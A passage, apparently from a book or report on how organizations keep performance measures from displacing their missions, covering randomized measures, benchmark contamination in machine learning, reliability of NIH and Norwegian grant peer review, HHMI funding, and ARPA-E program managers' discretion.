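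The coin toss also has to make a large difference to how much each task counts. If the losing task still counted for half as much as the winning one, the risk-averse worker in this example would go back to spending all 10 hours on A. The table shows the hours on A and B under each scheme, including one in which the employer chooses what to pay for after seeing the results.

| What the employer pays for | Risk-averse worker | Risk-neutral worker |
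|---|---|---|
| Both tasks, at the same known rate | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| One task, picked by coin toss | 5.5 and 4.5 | 10 and 0 |
| Both, with the loser of the toss at half rate | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| Whichever task shows the weaker result | 4.5 and 5.5 | 4.5 and 5.5 |

In the full model, randomizing does best when workers only slightly prefer one task and dislike risk, the employer badly needs both tasks done, and the measures contain little error or their errors are correlated. It does worse than a scheme that workers know if the employer already knows which task each worker finds easier, or if workers are not risk-averse enough to hedge.

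Repetition weakens it too. A worker who faced a new toss every month and cared about the year's total would put practically all the time into A, because the luck mostly evens out over twelve tosses. A single large annual draw would preserve the incentive, but workers would resent that version most, since two people with identical records could receive very different pay.

Choosing measures at random also does little to stop outright faking. The Phoenix hospital staff who falsified waiting times, for example, could have falsified a second record as well. Ederer and colleagues' model does not cover faking, since its worker neglects B but does not lie about it. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) models people who manipulate their results to look better than they are, and finds that randomizing the order of the tests never helps deter them.

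Courty and Marschke suggest a random draw that would have suited the job-training program. The department could have checked each trainee's employment on a random date within a long window, so that centers had no particular day to prepare for. They compare this to tax authorities choosing some returns for audit at random. This seems a good suggestion, because a trainee in steady work will pass on any date, and childcare that stops after thirteen weeks won't cover a two-year window. However, managers wait longer for results when the window is longer.

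### Choosing the weights afterwards

An organization can also tell workers what the measures are but decide how much each one counts only after seeing the results. In theory this does more than a coin toss to even out effort, because a worker who neglects B can expect an employer that wants to save money to pay mainly for B. In the simplified example, even a risk-neutral worker does best by making the two results equal, with 4.5 hours on A and 5.5 on B. Ederer and colleagues report that in their model, too, choosing afterwards produces a more even split than a random draw and exposes the worker to less risk.

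The scheme works because the employer is looking for the cheapest way to pay, but other employers will have other motives. Workers are also unlikely to think that motive fair, especially when the employer has told them that both tasks matter. Giving supervisors the freedom to choose led to complaints of favoritism at the retail bank that dropped its scorecard. Manheim warns that a completely open choice afterwards often just justifies a decision already made.

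He suggests limiting the choice to the weights, or to throwing out a measure that people have clearly gamed, and giving the decision to someone with no stake in it. If workers know that a gamed measure may end up counting for nothing, they have less reason to game it. But they don't learn how they did until the end, so the scheme gives them little guidance along the way.

### How much testing there has been

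Few experiments test these schemes directly. Economists have tested pay by lottery, and bonus rules with a catch that workers may overlook, but mainly to find out whether people work harder or notice the catch, so the results don't show whether hiding or randomizing measures protects a mission. The case for random draws and for weights chosen afterwards rests mostly on models, and the job-training history shows what happens when an organization changes its measures openly and slowly. An organization could learn a good deal about random draws by using them in half its offices and checking both halves with an audit measure.

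### Refreshed test sets in machine learning

Machine learning has used hidden measures for decades. Researchers train a system on one set of examples and score it on a held-out set it has not seen. Benchmarks are shared tests of this kind that let different groups compare their systems. Developers know what sort of questions to expect but are not supposed to train on the questions themselves.

This arrangement has held up better than one might expect. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set for the image-recognition benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, but the systems ranked in nearly the same order. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of tuning against the old test. The result also illustrates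 the problem of lost comparison, because scores on even a careful copy of the test could not be compared with the old ones.

Language models made leaks much more likely, because they learn from enormous amounts of internet text, which may include benchmark questions and their answers. This is called contamination. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) commissioned about a thousand new problems in the style of a popular arithmetic benchmark. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of having memorized the old ones.

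New questions don't help if developers can choose which scores to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having users write questions and vote between two anonymous answers, so its questions are always new. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released its Llama 4 models. If the scores of 27 versions differed only by luck, the best score would overstate their quality by about two standard errors on average. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper's analysis. Requiring every tested version to appear on the leaderboard would remove most of the advantage of private testing.

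New questions also don't fix a benchmark that tests the wrong skill. A model can earn a legitimately high score on them every month without being any better at the work people want it to do.

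## Judgment by expert reviewers

A hidden or rotating measure can miss the mission as badly as a published one. Another remedy is to replace the formula with people who understand the work, who read it and judge how well it serves the mission. In Texarkana, teaching children the answers raised the scores, but an experienced teacher observing the class would probably have noticed. Reviewers can also give credit for things nobody thought to list in advance, which matters a lot in research.

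Reviewers can be ignorant, biased, rushed or loyal to friends. Applicants can also learn what reviewers like and write for them, just as people game a numerical measure. Research funding is a good setting for studying these problems because agencies have used expert panels for decades and kept the scores.

### From opinions to a ranking

Much of the evidence comes from the R01, the main grant for individual research projects at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. From 1980 to 2008, the years with the best data, each proposal went to one of about 200 committees of scientists, organized by topic. One to three members read it closely and gave it a preliminary score based on its significance, approach and innovation, the investigator's skill, and the research environment. The committee used those scores to reject 40 to 50% of proposals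 without discussing them. It discussed the rest, and then every member scored each one anonymously.

NIH averaged these scores and turned the average into a percentile that ranked the proposal against others the same committee had reviewed. Lower percentiles were better. Each NIH institute then generally funded proposals in order until its money ran out, at a cut-off known as the payline.

Reviewers read each proposal carefully, but their scores are then averaged, which hides their disagreements. On a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst, scores of 3, 3 and 3 give the same average as scores of 1, 1 and 7, but the second proposal has two enthusiasts and a skeptic, who may have found a fatal flaw or missed the point. Because funding depends on whether the average meets a cutoff, called the payline, a tiny difference in averages can decide whether a proposal receives a full grant or nothing.

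Measures can also influence reviewers earlier, while they are still reading. A tired reviewer with a dozen proposals can see that an applicant has published in a famous journal and take that as proof of good work. A journal's fame usually rests on its impact factor, the average number of citations its recent articles receive. A few articles account for most of a journal's citations, so the average is a poor guide to any one article. Reviewers who sincerely rely on it are surrogating, and applicants who notice have a reason to focus on getting into famous journals instead of answering their research questions.

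### How well scores predict results

If panels can recognize good research, grants with better scores should produce more of it. NIH's records can be used to test this on 137,215 R01 grants awarded from 1980 through 2008. The measures are the number of papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and related patents. Comparing only funded grants avoids mistaking the effect of receiving funding for a difference in the quality of the proposals. A score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 14.6% fewer papers and 18.6% fewer citations.

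That could be because panels favor eminent scientists, who would have done well anyway. But among grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year, and whose applicants had similar publication records, experience, past grants and institutions, the gap narrows to 7.3% fewer papers and 14.8% fewer citations. Panels apparently learn something from a proposal that they could not have learned from the applicant's CV.

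Reviewers' scores were most informative about the best work. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1% and 14% fewer patents. The scores did not help avoid papers that hardly anyone cited.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same records and came to a gloomier conclusion. Many of the older grants had scores too poor to win funding today, so they kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variance in productivity. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations. If an agency could afford only half of these grants and chose them by score, a grant that would end up in the top half for citations would have a 58% chance of being funded, compared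 with 50% if the agency chose at random.

The two analyses are compatible because citations vary enormously from grant to grant, with a mean of 291 and a standard deviation of 574. An 18.6% drop from the mean is 54 citations, or 0.094 of a standard deviation. Squaring that gives the share of the variance that a straight-line relationship would explain, about 0.9%. A score is therefore nearly useless for predicting which of two funded grants will do better, but it is still useful to an agency that awards thousands of them, because a small average gain adds up. For a foundation choosing five projects a year, the results would depend mostly on luck.

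These figures probably understate how well panels can judge proposals, because these grants had all beaten most of the competition. Scores may not predict results within the group they were used to select. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound proposals from seriously flawed ones. However, data on funded grants can't show how many excellent ideas the panels turned down.

Citations are also an imperfect measure for auditing expert review. Largely the same scientists review proposals and cite papers, so a review score might predict citations because both reflect the same fashions. NIH's mission is to improve health, but linking individual grants to patients' health is far harder than counting papers.

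Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could simply identify the top 20% of proposals, and that NIH could then draw lots among them or choose according to its priorities. The Health Research Council of New Zealand had already begun using a lottery for its Explorer Grants. A lottery would remove the incentive to polish a good proposal until it looks slightly better than similar ones. But it would also discard whatever reviewers know about the very best proposals, and in Fang and colleagues' data, grants at the 2nd percentile or better received significantly more citations than the rest.

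### How much reviewers agree

Scores predict poorly partly because they depend on who gives them. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and estimated the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variation that comes from differences between proposals rather than from differences between reviewers or chance. For a single review, reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders, while researchers commonly call 0.75 good.

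Averaging k independent reviews divides the variance of their noise by k, just as it does for independent measures. If ρ is the reliability of a single review, then:

reliability of the average = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

| Reviews per proposal | Funder with the least reliable reviews (ρ = 0.18) | Funder with the most reliable reviews (ρ = 0.29) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
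| 10 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 14 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The funders averaged between 3.5 and 4.7 reviews per proposal. To reach a reliability of 0.75, the funder with the most reliable reviews would need 8 per proposal, and the funder with the least reliable would need 14, roughly three times as many as it has now. Adding reviewers can't average out a prejudice they all hold, just as combining measures can't remove a flaw they share.

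Reliability can be low even when reviewers' scores are close. The Foundation Dam had the least reliable reviews of the funders but also the smallest disagreements in absolute terms. Its proposals received similar scores, so even small disagreements were enough to scramble their order.

Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that removing all differences in how harsh or lenient reviewers are would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%, so funders would gain little by adjusting scores to correct for this. Most disagreement came from how particular reviewers responded to particular proposals. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than others, perhaps because they saw more to argue about, while those assigned to review the proposal in depth disagreed about 6% less. Hesselberg and colleagues also cite a Cochrane review that found only ten controlled trials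 of training for reviewers, and no clear evidence that any method works.

Funders often rely on discussion to settle differences between reviewers. To test this process, researchers at the University of Wisconsin reproduced NIH's review with 43 reviewers and 25 real proposals. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research proposed. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides by team members Carnes and Pier (2017), reports agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between different panels was −0.05. Discussion led reviewers to agree with others on their panel,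 but it did not lead different panels to the same judgments.

The proposals in this experiment were unusually hard to tell apart because NIH had eventually funded all of them, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains. But reviewers may not agree much more when proposals vary more in quality. When 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which NIH had turned down, agreement was low on every part of the official scoring sheet.

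Discussion also lets reviewers' status affect the result. In a field experiment, 247 faculty members at seven US medical schools scored proposals and then saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers. They changed their own scores 47% of the time. The most highly cited scientists did so 24% less often than the others, so a proposal championed by an eminent reviewer has an advantage unrelated to its merits.

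However, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among the experts, almost always three for each proposal, who judged proposals for a European Union research program, even before they met to reach a consensus. The strength of the proposals and the stiff competition may explain part of this. Reviewers agree more easily about what to reject. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding for 81 to 82% of the weaker proposals but only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap arises because two reviewers can differ widely over how bad a proposal is and still both reject it. Even so, expert judgment looks much better suited to removing unsound work than to ranking the good work that remains.

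### Novel ideas and reviewers close to the field

Random disagreement among reviewers wastes effort, but a bias they share can push a whole field in one direction. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) looked for such biases by running a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for ideas about endocrine disease and received 150 short proposals, each by one scientist. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished faculty members, some of whom worked on the disease, and gave each 15 randomly chosen proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

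Because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, any link between their backgrounds and their scores is probably causal. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, with a difference of about one point between the nearest and most distant reviewers. Boudreau and colleagues tested whether reviewers were marking down their rivals. If so, scores should have dropped most sharply for work that was very close to the reviewer's own, or close and also novel, but neither happened. They think specialists notice more of a proposal's flaws, while everyone can see its strengths.

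They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature, using the standard keywords that librarians attach to medical papers. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower. In a straight-line model, the most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points below the least novel one, after allowing for topic, length, references and the author's record.

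Nobody can assign novelty at random, so this finding is less secure than the one about distance. Highly novel proposals might be worse on average, and the experiment could not measure their true quality. If they were merely riskier, reviewers would probably have disagreed about them more, but the spread of scores was no wider for novel proposals than for familiar ones. Reviewers apparently didn't treat them as risky proposals that might succeed. If the penalty for novelty is a mistake, adding reviewers won't fix it, and neither will hiding authors' names, which the experiment already did.

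This is a serious weakness for a research organization. An applicant who knows about the penalty will propose something safe, and everyone will believe the panel is choosing on merit. The panel's taste then becomes the measure without anyone cheating.

The results on distance matter in practice because the people who know most about a proposal tend to be its author's friends and competitors. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied this at NIH, where reviewers know who the applicants are. She treated applicants as closer to a committee when its members had cited their work. She then compared the committee's decisions with a citation-based estimate of each project's quality that the reviewers could not have seen.

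If connected reviewers were only doing favors, their applicants would have better odds at every level of quality, whereas reviewers who knew more would fund more of the good projects and reject more of the weak ones. Li found both effects. *Do experts really know better?*, an American Economic Association chart adapted from her article, shows that the chance of funding rose faster with future citations when reviewers worked in a related field. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so Li warns that a rule seeking impartial reviewers could lower the quality of the research that NIH funds.

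Familiarity therefore helped applicants at NIH and hurt them at the medical school. Boudreau and colleagues point out that NIH's reviewers knew the applicants' names and deliberated together, while their own reviewers did neither. One explanation for both results is that reviewers are stricter about subjects they know and kinder to people they know. An organization could keep the strictness and reduce the favoritism by hiding names from close experts, but in a small field they will often recognize the work anyway.

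### Judging people less often

A panel that reviews projects every few years gives scientists a reason to promise only what they can deliver. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private charity, instead chooses scientists and pays them for several years to pursue whatever they think best. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares changes in the output of HHMI investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with changes in the output of NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The paper weights the comparison group so that its members' earlier records resemble those of the HHMI investigators.

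The HHMI investigators published about 39% more papers after their appointments than the comparison would predict, and about 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also moved into new topics more often and produced more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before. Scientists who had only become better at pleasing reviewers would be unlikely to show this combination, which looks more like the result of taking bigger risks.

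The two kinds of funding differed in many ways at once:

| | HHMI investigators | NIH grantees |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers judge | The scientist | A project described in advance |
| Length of support | Five years, often renewed | Usually three to five years |
| Early failure | Lenient first review, and a gradual end to funding for those who lose it | Renewal depends on results, with little allowance for failure |
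| Changing direction | Free to do so | Tied more closely to the stated aims |
| Feedback | Detailed, from eminent scientists | Written comments on the proposal |
| Money and prestige | More of both | Less of both |

The study doesn't show which of these mattered. Longer terms, freedom and tolerance of failure all seem plausible causes, but so does more money. HHMI's selectors may also have spotted rising scientists whose promise was not yet visible in their publication records, in which case some of the gain would have happened without HHMI. The outcome is also measured by citations, which the HHMI name may have increased by drawing attention to the papers.

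A group that wants to copy HHMI's program should copy most of it. Giving people five years but holding them to a list of promised results would keep the pressure to play safe, and giving them freedom for only one year would leave too little time to use it. The arrangement also depends heavily on choosing the right people, since a weak choice is funded for years. HHMI chose from scientists who already had impressive records, which is hard to do in a new field where few people have one.

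### Attempts to replace counts with judgment

Universities and funders have spent over a decade trying to keep counts from replacing judgment when they assess researchers. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which began at a meeting of cell biologists in 2012, asks institutions not to use journal impact factors as a substitute for judging individual articles or scientists, especially in hiring, promotion and funding. The Leiden Manifesto, which five specialists in research measurement published in *Nature* in 2015, sets out ten principles. They call for using numbers to support expert assessment, never to replace it, and for regularly scrutinizing the measures themselves.

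The 2022 agreement of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) goes further by committing signatories to rely mainly on qualitative judgment, centered on peer review, and to drop inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index. The h-index combines how many papers a scientist has written with how often others cite them. Signatories also promise to publish an action plan and to revise their criteria within five years.

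By 2025 more than 20,000 people and organizations had signed DORA, and more than 700 organizations had signed the CoARA agreement. Signing takes little effort, so the number of signatures is a weak measure of reform. There is little good evidence so far that signing changes whom a university hires, or that the new choices lead to better research, and CoARA's earliest members don't reach their five-year mark until 2027. A funder could find out more by removing journal names from a random half of its applications and seeing whether reviewers picked different people. Such a test is needed because a committee can drop the impact factor from its forms while its members still know which journals are famous, just as partners at Clifford Chance still knew their associates' hours.

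The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) is the largest standing experiment in judging research by reading it. Panels of academics read the work that universities submit and grade it from one to four stars. The rules for the 2021 exercise barred panels from using journal impact factors or rankings, although some panels could consult citation counts. When the UK funding bodies compared the panels' 2014 grades with citation measures, the two often disagreed about individual papers, so the panels weren't just counting citations, but the comparison doesn't show which measured quality more accurately.

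The reviewers' judgments still become numerical grades, which determine how the government divides about £2 billion a year among universities and which league tables turn into averages. In 2014 universities could choose which researchers to submit, and many left out those whose work might lower the average. The 2021 rules required them to submit everyone with significant responsibility for research, and critics then accused some universities of moving weaker researchers onto teaching-only contracts. Expert review made the grades harder to fake, but it didn't stop universities from choosing whose work was graded.

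The next exercise is due in 2029. In September 2025 the funding bodies paused preparations for three months to reconsider the design, after complaints about its burden and about plans to give more weight to research culture. When they resumed in December, they put more weight on the research itself than the earlier plan had.

In the United States, the debate in 2026 is about whether expert judgment should count for less. The White House Office of Management and Budget has proposed a rule that would require senior political appointees to review all discretionary grants before agencies issue them and would prohibit routine deference to expert recommendations. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that opposes the rule, concedes that peer review is biased against novelty but calls it "far better than non-expert judgment." The evidence for that claim is only indirect. Li compared reviewers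 who were more and less familiar with an applicant's work, and the 1980–2008 grant records allow a comparison of better and worse scores from expert panels, but neither compares experts with officials who lack scientific training. It would be surprising if such officials made better decisions, given that even modest differences in familiarity changed the quality of decisions at NIH, but the size of the gap is unknown.

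### What makes a reviewer trustworthy

Expertise matters most when the choice is between good proposals. Boudreau and colleagues compared a ranking based on the closest experts' scores with one based on all the reviewers' scores, and a proposal's position differed by an average of 32 places out of 150. When they removed some of the noise from the experts' scores, the two rankings differed even more for the strongest proposals, which suggests that the experts saw real differences that the others missed. Averaging the scores of many less expert reviewers may never recover that knowledge.

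Organizations often confuse two parts of independence. Reviewers should have nothing to gain from the decision, and they should form their views before hearing anyone else's. Li's results suggest being flexible about the first, since banning everyone with a connection also removes the people who know most. Excluding close collaborators and direct competitors and requiring reviewers to declare other ties is usually enough. Getting independent first opinions takes almost no effort, since each reviewer can write down a score and reasons before the panel meets. The organization can keep those scores so that anyone can later check whether the discussion added information or only made reviewers conform.

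Time is the requirement organizations most often neglect. Each year tens of thousands of experts in the United States help evaluate more than 89,000 applications to NIH and the National Science Foundation, most of them on top of their own research. Rushed reviewers fall back on journal names, institutions and past grants, which reintroduces the measures that expert review was meant to replace. The Norwegian finding that reviewers disagreed less when they had to go into depth is small but consistent with this. Reducing the number or length of proposals may lead to more careful reading than recruiting extra reviewers would.

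Reviewers' reputations should also depend partly on the quality of their judgments. A member of a large committee who votes anonymously loses nothing by being wrong about a project that fails five years later, and nobody learns about the good projects the committee rejected. Signed reviews would make reviewers more careful, but they would also discourage a junior scientist from criticizing a senior one who may later review her. An organization can avoid most of these problems by keeping reviewers' names private and keeping long-term records of their judgments. Reviewers would state what they expect a project to achieve and how confident they are, and the organization would later check these forecasts against the results. It should reward careful reasoning and honest confidence rather than the share of chosen projects that succeed, because that share would become another measure, which reviewers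 could raise by backing only safe work.

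## Program managers with authority over money and direction

When a review panel makes a funding decision, no single person is accountable for it. Some agencies instead give one program manager a budget, a problem to solve and the authority to change course. The best-known example is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The government founded it as ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, to guard against further technological surprises. By 2018 it was spending about $3 billion a year on outside research through roughly 100 program managers, or about $30 million each.

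Historians give DARPA part of the credit for the internet, the personal computer and the laser. The US government has since set up similar agencies for homeland security, intelligence and energy. The energy agency, ARPA-E, received its first funding in 2009. Most of the figures on this remedy come from ARPA-E because it gave researchers access to its records, which DARPA has rarely done.

### How the ARPA model works

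*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes such agencies as independent of the departments that fund them. ARPA-E's director reports straight to the Secretary of Energy, and at both ARPA-E and DARPA few layers of management separate program managers from the top. Both agencies can hire outside the usual civil service rules and write unusual contracts, so a DARPA manager can give a researcher millions of dollars "practically overnight." Program managers come from universities, companies and other parts of government, and serve for three to five years.

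A new manager arrives without a program and has to design one. At ARPA-E, which calls its managers program directors, this can take up to 18 months of a three-year term. The director talks to researchers, holds workshops and looks for promising work that nobody is funding, then pitches a program to the agency's leaders, who accept it or ask for more exploration. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), several former directors felt that the worst outcome for a first pitch was that nobody challenged it. A finished program has a budget and a technical target. A 2010 program on electric-car batteries, for example, aimed for $250 or less per kilowatt-hour of storage, when a typical system cost $800 to $1,200.

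The manager then chooses the projects. DARPA's managers can do this without asking outside reviewers. ARPA-E faces more political scrutiny, so it collects outside reviews and lets applicants reply to them, but the program director decides what to recommend and the agency's director nearly always agrees. Managers also shape the teams. When Robert Taylor was setting up the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, he chose an assembled team over the defense company Raytheon because he thought the team was a better cultural fit.

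Most public funders let researchers run their own projects once they have the money, but ARPA managers receive quarterly progress reports and can change a project's milestones, budget or timetable, or stop it.

Azoulay and colleagues suspect that these practices work much better together than apart, although nobody has tested this. It seems likely, at least for choosing and stopping projects, because a foundation that let its staff pick risky projects but never stop one would have to fund every mistake to the end.

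### Why one person's judgment might protect the mission

At NIH, a proposal that narrowly misses the payline usually goes unfunded, even if everyone involved thinks the line is misplaced. A program manager with authority over money and direction can drop a measure that has stopped tracking the mission. Suppose a battery team misses its milestone because it has discovered why a whole class of materials fails. A manager who understands the result could rewrite the milestone around it, whereas a fixed rule would end the project.

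Fixed terms should help too. Merton blamed goal displacement on the careers, salaries and pensions that reward officials for keeping to the rules. A manager who will return to a university in three years has no pension to protect and less reason to build up a record of safe choices.

The manager also chose the target and knows what it leaves out, which may reduce surrogation. Choi and colleagues found less surrogation among managers who had helped select a strategy, though they studied this in accounting experiments, not research agencies. Pride could increase it, since people don't like admitting that a target they invented was poor.

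Because program managers have this authority, an ARPA project team has much less freedom to choose its own direction than HHMI's investigators had. Azoulay and colleagues argue that the manager does the exploring instead, by picking an overlooked problem and funding several ways to solve it. If they are right, the agency's results depend heavily on whom it hires as managers.

### Milestones and go/no-go reviews

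A manager with ten projects needs to know which ones are working, so managers still use measures, in the form of milestones. ARPA-E's 2010 program on storing electricity for the grid required applicants to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Storage that cheap would have transformed the electricity industry, so the target was close to the mission, and the industry later adopted it as a benchmark. But an optimistic applicant can make a projection without building anything, and cost per kilowatt-hour doesn't measure how long a battery will last.

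DARPA has given its milestones more weight at some times than at others. In a go/no-go review, a project continues if it has met its milestone and otherwise ends. Azoulay and colleagues, drawing on a history by Fuchs, associate these reviews with the directors Tony Tether and George Heilmeier, whose list of questions for new proposals is still in use.

| Period | How DARPA ran its projects | What it emphasized |
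|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Broad calls for ideas, bets on the right people, wide autonomy for managers | High-risk military technology that lacked private support |
| 1975–1977, under Heilmeier | Milestones and go/no-go reviews | Military applications |
| 1990s | Broad calls again, more discretion for researchers | Early-stage research |
| 2001–2008, under Tether | Timelines with go/no-go milestones | Turning discoveries into military uses |

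DARPA required quarterly progress reports in all four periods, but under Heilmeier and Tether a disappointing result was more likely to end the project.

Annual reviews can distort research. Suppose a team must pass two of them. It can pursue a familiar design with a 90% chance of passing each review, or a new design with a 60% chance that would be worth ten times as much if it succeeded. The familiar design passes both reviews 81% of the time and the new one 36% of the time. If success with the familiar design is worth 1, the new design is worth 3.6 on average and the familiar one 0.81, so the agency should prefer the new one. The team has salaries to pay, so it will probably prefer the familiar design and propose milestones it already knows it can meet.

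If the manager forgives half of all missed milestones because the team learned something useful, the team's chance of surviving both reviews rises to 64% with the new design and 90% with the other. Choosing the new design then puts the team's jobs at much less additional risk. The National Academies' committee cites similar economic theory by Gustavo Manso, which holds that strict termination and short-term pay for results suit small improvements to a known technology, while the search for a new one requires long horizons and tolerance for early failure.

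DARPA's history doesn't show whether the strict periods produced worse research. Under Tether, the share of its money going to academic researchers fell by half while the total stayed constant, a large change in who did the work. But the mission had changed as well. In the Nixon years Congress had required military research to have a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function," and Tether wanted to bridge the gap between discovery and military use. A go/no-go review may be the right tool for a device that is nearly finished. The ARPANET dates from the looser 1960s, but people remember that decade's successes better than its failures, and its projects have had sixty years to prove themselves.

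### Funding proposals that reviewers scored low

ARPA-E kept both its reviewers' scores and its directors' decisions, so researchers can see where the two disagree. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) examined 1,216 full proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015, of which it selected 31%. They excluded the "open" competitions, in which several directors decided together.

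Most proposals had two to four reviewers, who scored them from 1 to 5 on four criteria: likely impact on ARPA-E's mission, scientific and technical merit, the team's qualifications, and the soundness of its management plan. The first three usually counted for 30% each and the last for 10%.

For each program, Goldstein and Kearney counted the proposals that the director selected and drew a hypothetical cut-off after the same number of top-scoring proposals. In the electric-car battery program, the director selected nine of 74 proposals, so the cut-off fell at the ninth-highest average score. An agency that followed only the scores would have rejected everything below it. Goldstein and Kearney call the projects below the cut-off that the director funded "promoted."

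Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted. The share would have been closer to 69% if directors had ignored the reviewers' scores, so they agreed with the reviewers to some extent. An extra point on the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if ARPA-E had followed the ranking.

When two proposals had the same average score, directors tended to favor the one reviewers disagreed about. Goldstein and Kearney estimate that a proposal with scores of 3, 4 and 5 had about a 14-point better chance of selection than one with three 4s. That estimate becomes unreliable when they exclude proposals with fewer than three reviews, but the directors' preference for proposals with at least one very high score becomes stronger. A low score from another reviewer did little to deter them. Ranking by averages, as NIH does,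 tends to hide such proposals.

Directors told Goldstein and Kearney in interviews that they sometimes ignored reviewers' scores and read the comments instead. They might discount a reviewer whose expertise was far from the topic, or choose a mix of approaches so that at least one would reach the target. The battery program funded new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs that didn't use lithium. An outside reviewer, who typically saw about six proposals, could not have judged that mix.

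Goldstein and Kearney tested whether 15 words in the reviews were linked to selection, and "creative" stood out. A proposal that one reviewer in three called creative was about 13 percentage points more likely to be selected than others in the same program with the same average score. This is suggestive at best, because one word in 15 could stand out by luck. "Novel" made no difference. Their evidence that discretion offsets reviewers' dislike of novelty therefore rests mostly on disagreement between reviewers, which is only a rough sign that an idea is new.

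They then looked for early results from the funded projects: a publication, a patent application, or market engagement, such as private investment, a new company or a commercial product. The table compares promoted projects with the rest, adjusting for program, type of organization and award size. The last column shows a range of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Early result | Share of all 165 projects | Promoted projects compared with others, in percentage points | Plausible range |
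|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3.1 | −14 to +20 |
| At least one of the three | 75% | +4.2 | −10 to +18 |
| All three | 8% | −1.6 | −17 to +13 |

None of these differences is distinguishable from zero, and Goldstein and Kearney conclude that directors gave up nothing significant in short-term performance. But the ranges are wide enough that a real difference in either direction is possible. Goldstein and Kearney repeated the test using each proposal's lowest score and then its highest score to define promotion. Two gaps appeared across all 15 comparisons. Projects with a low minimum score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 percentage points less likely to produce any early result. Chance alone would produce one or two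 such gaps, but a harsh reviewer may also have spotted a real flaw.

The more serious limitation is that nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals ARPA-E rejected would have done. Directors may have been good at spotting strong projects among the low scorers. Or the scores may have had little to do with early results, in which case choosing at random among the sound proposals could have worked as well. The NIH records, in which scores explained about 1% of the variation among well-rated grants, make the second explanation hard to dismiss. The paper discloses that Kearney invests with a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

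### Changing and ending projects

Directors who back more controversial projects need to catch failures early. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used ARPA-E's internal data to study what happened to projects after selection. Directors could abandon, shrink or expand a project, and they made changes often, especially to timelines. They responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Azoulay and colleagues report that projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early.

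Most of the other changes gave projects more time or money. Across the 165 finished projects, the average length grew from 2.2 to 2.7 years and the average award from $2.14 million to $2.38 million. Some of the extra time probably went to projects that were simply running late.

Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce papers, patents or other early results than projects that ended up at a similar size without being cut. Goldstein and Kearney take this as a sign that active management limits the risk of bold choices. The gap is consistent with directors recognizing weak projects, but the cuts themselves could explain some of it, since a team that knows its money is running out may stop writing papers.

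ARPA-E rates each project's status every quarter, and changes to budgets and timetables follow the ratings fairly closely. The ratings therefore have consequences, like the tickets at the help desk. The main safeguard is that the director who acts on a rating also talks to the team and can judge whether a poor rating reflects a temporary setback or a flawed idea.

### Staff discretion at NIH and NSF

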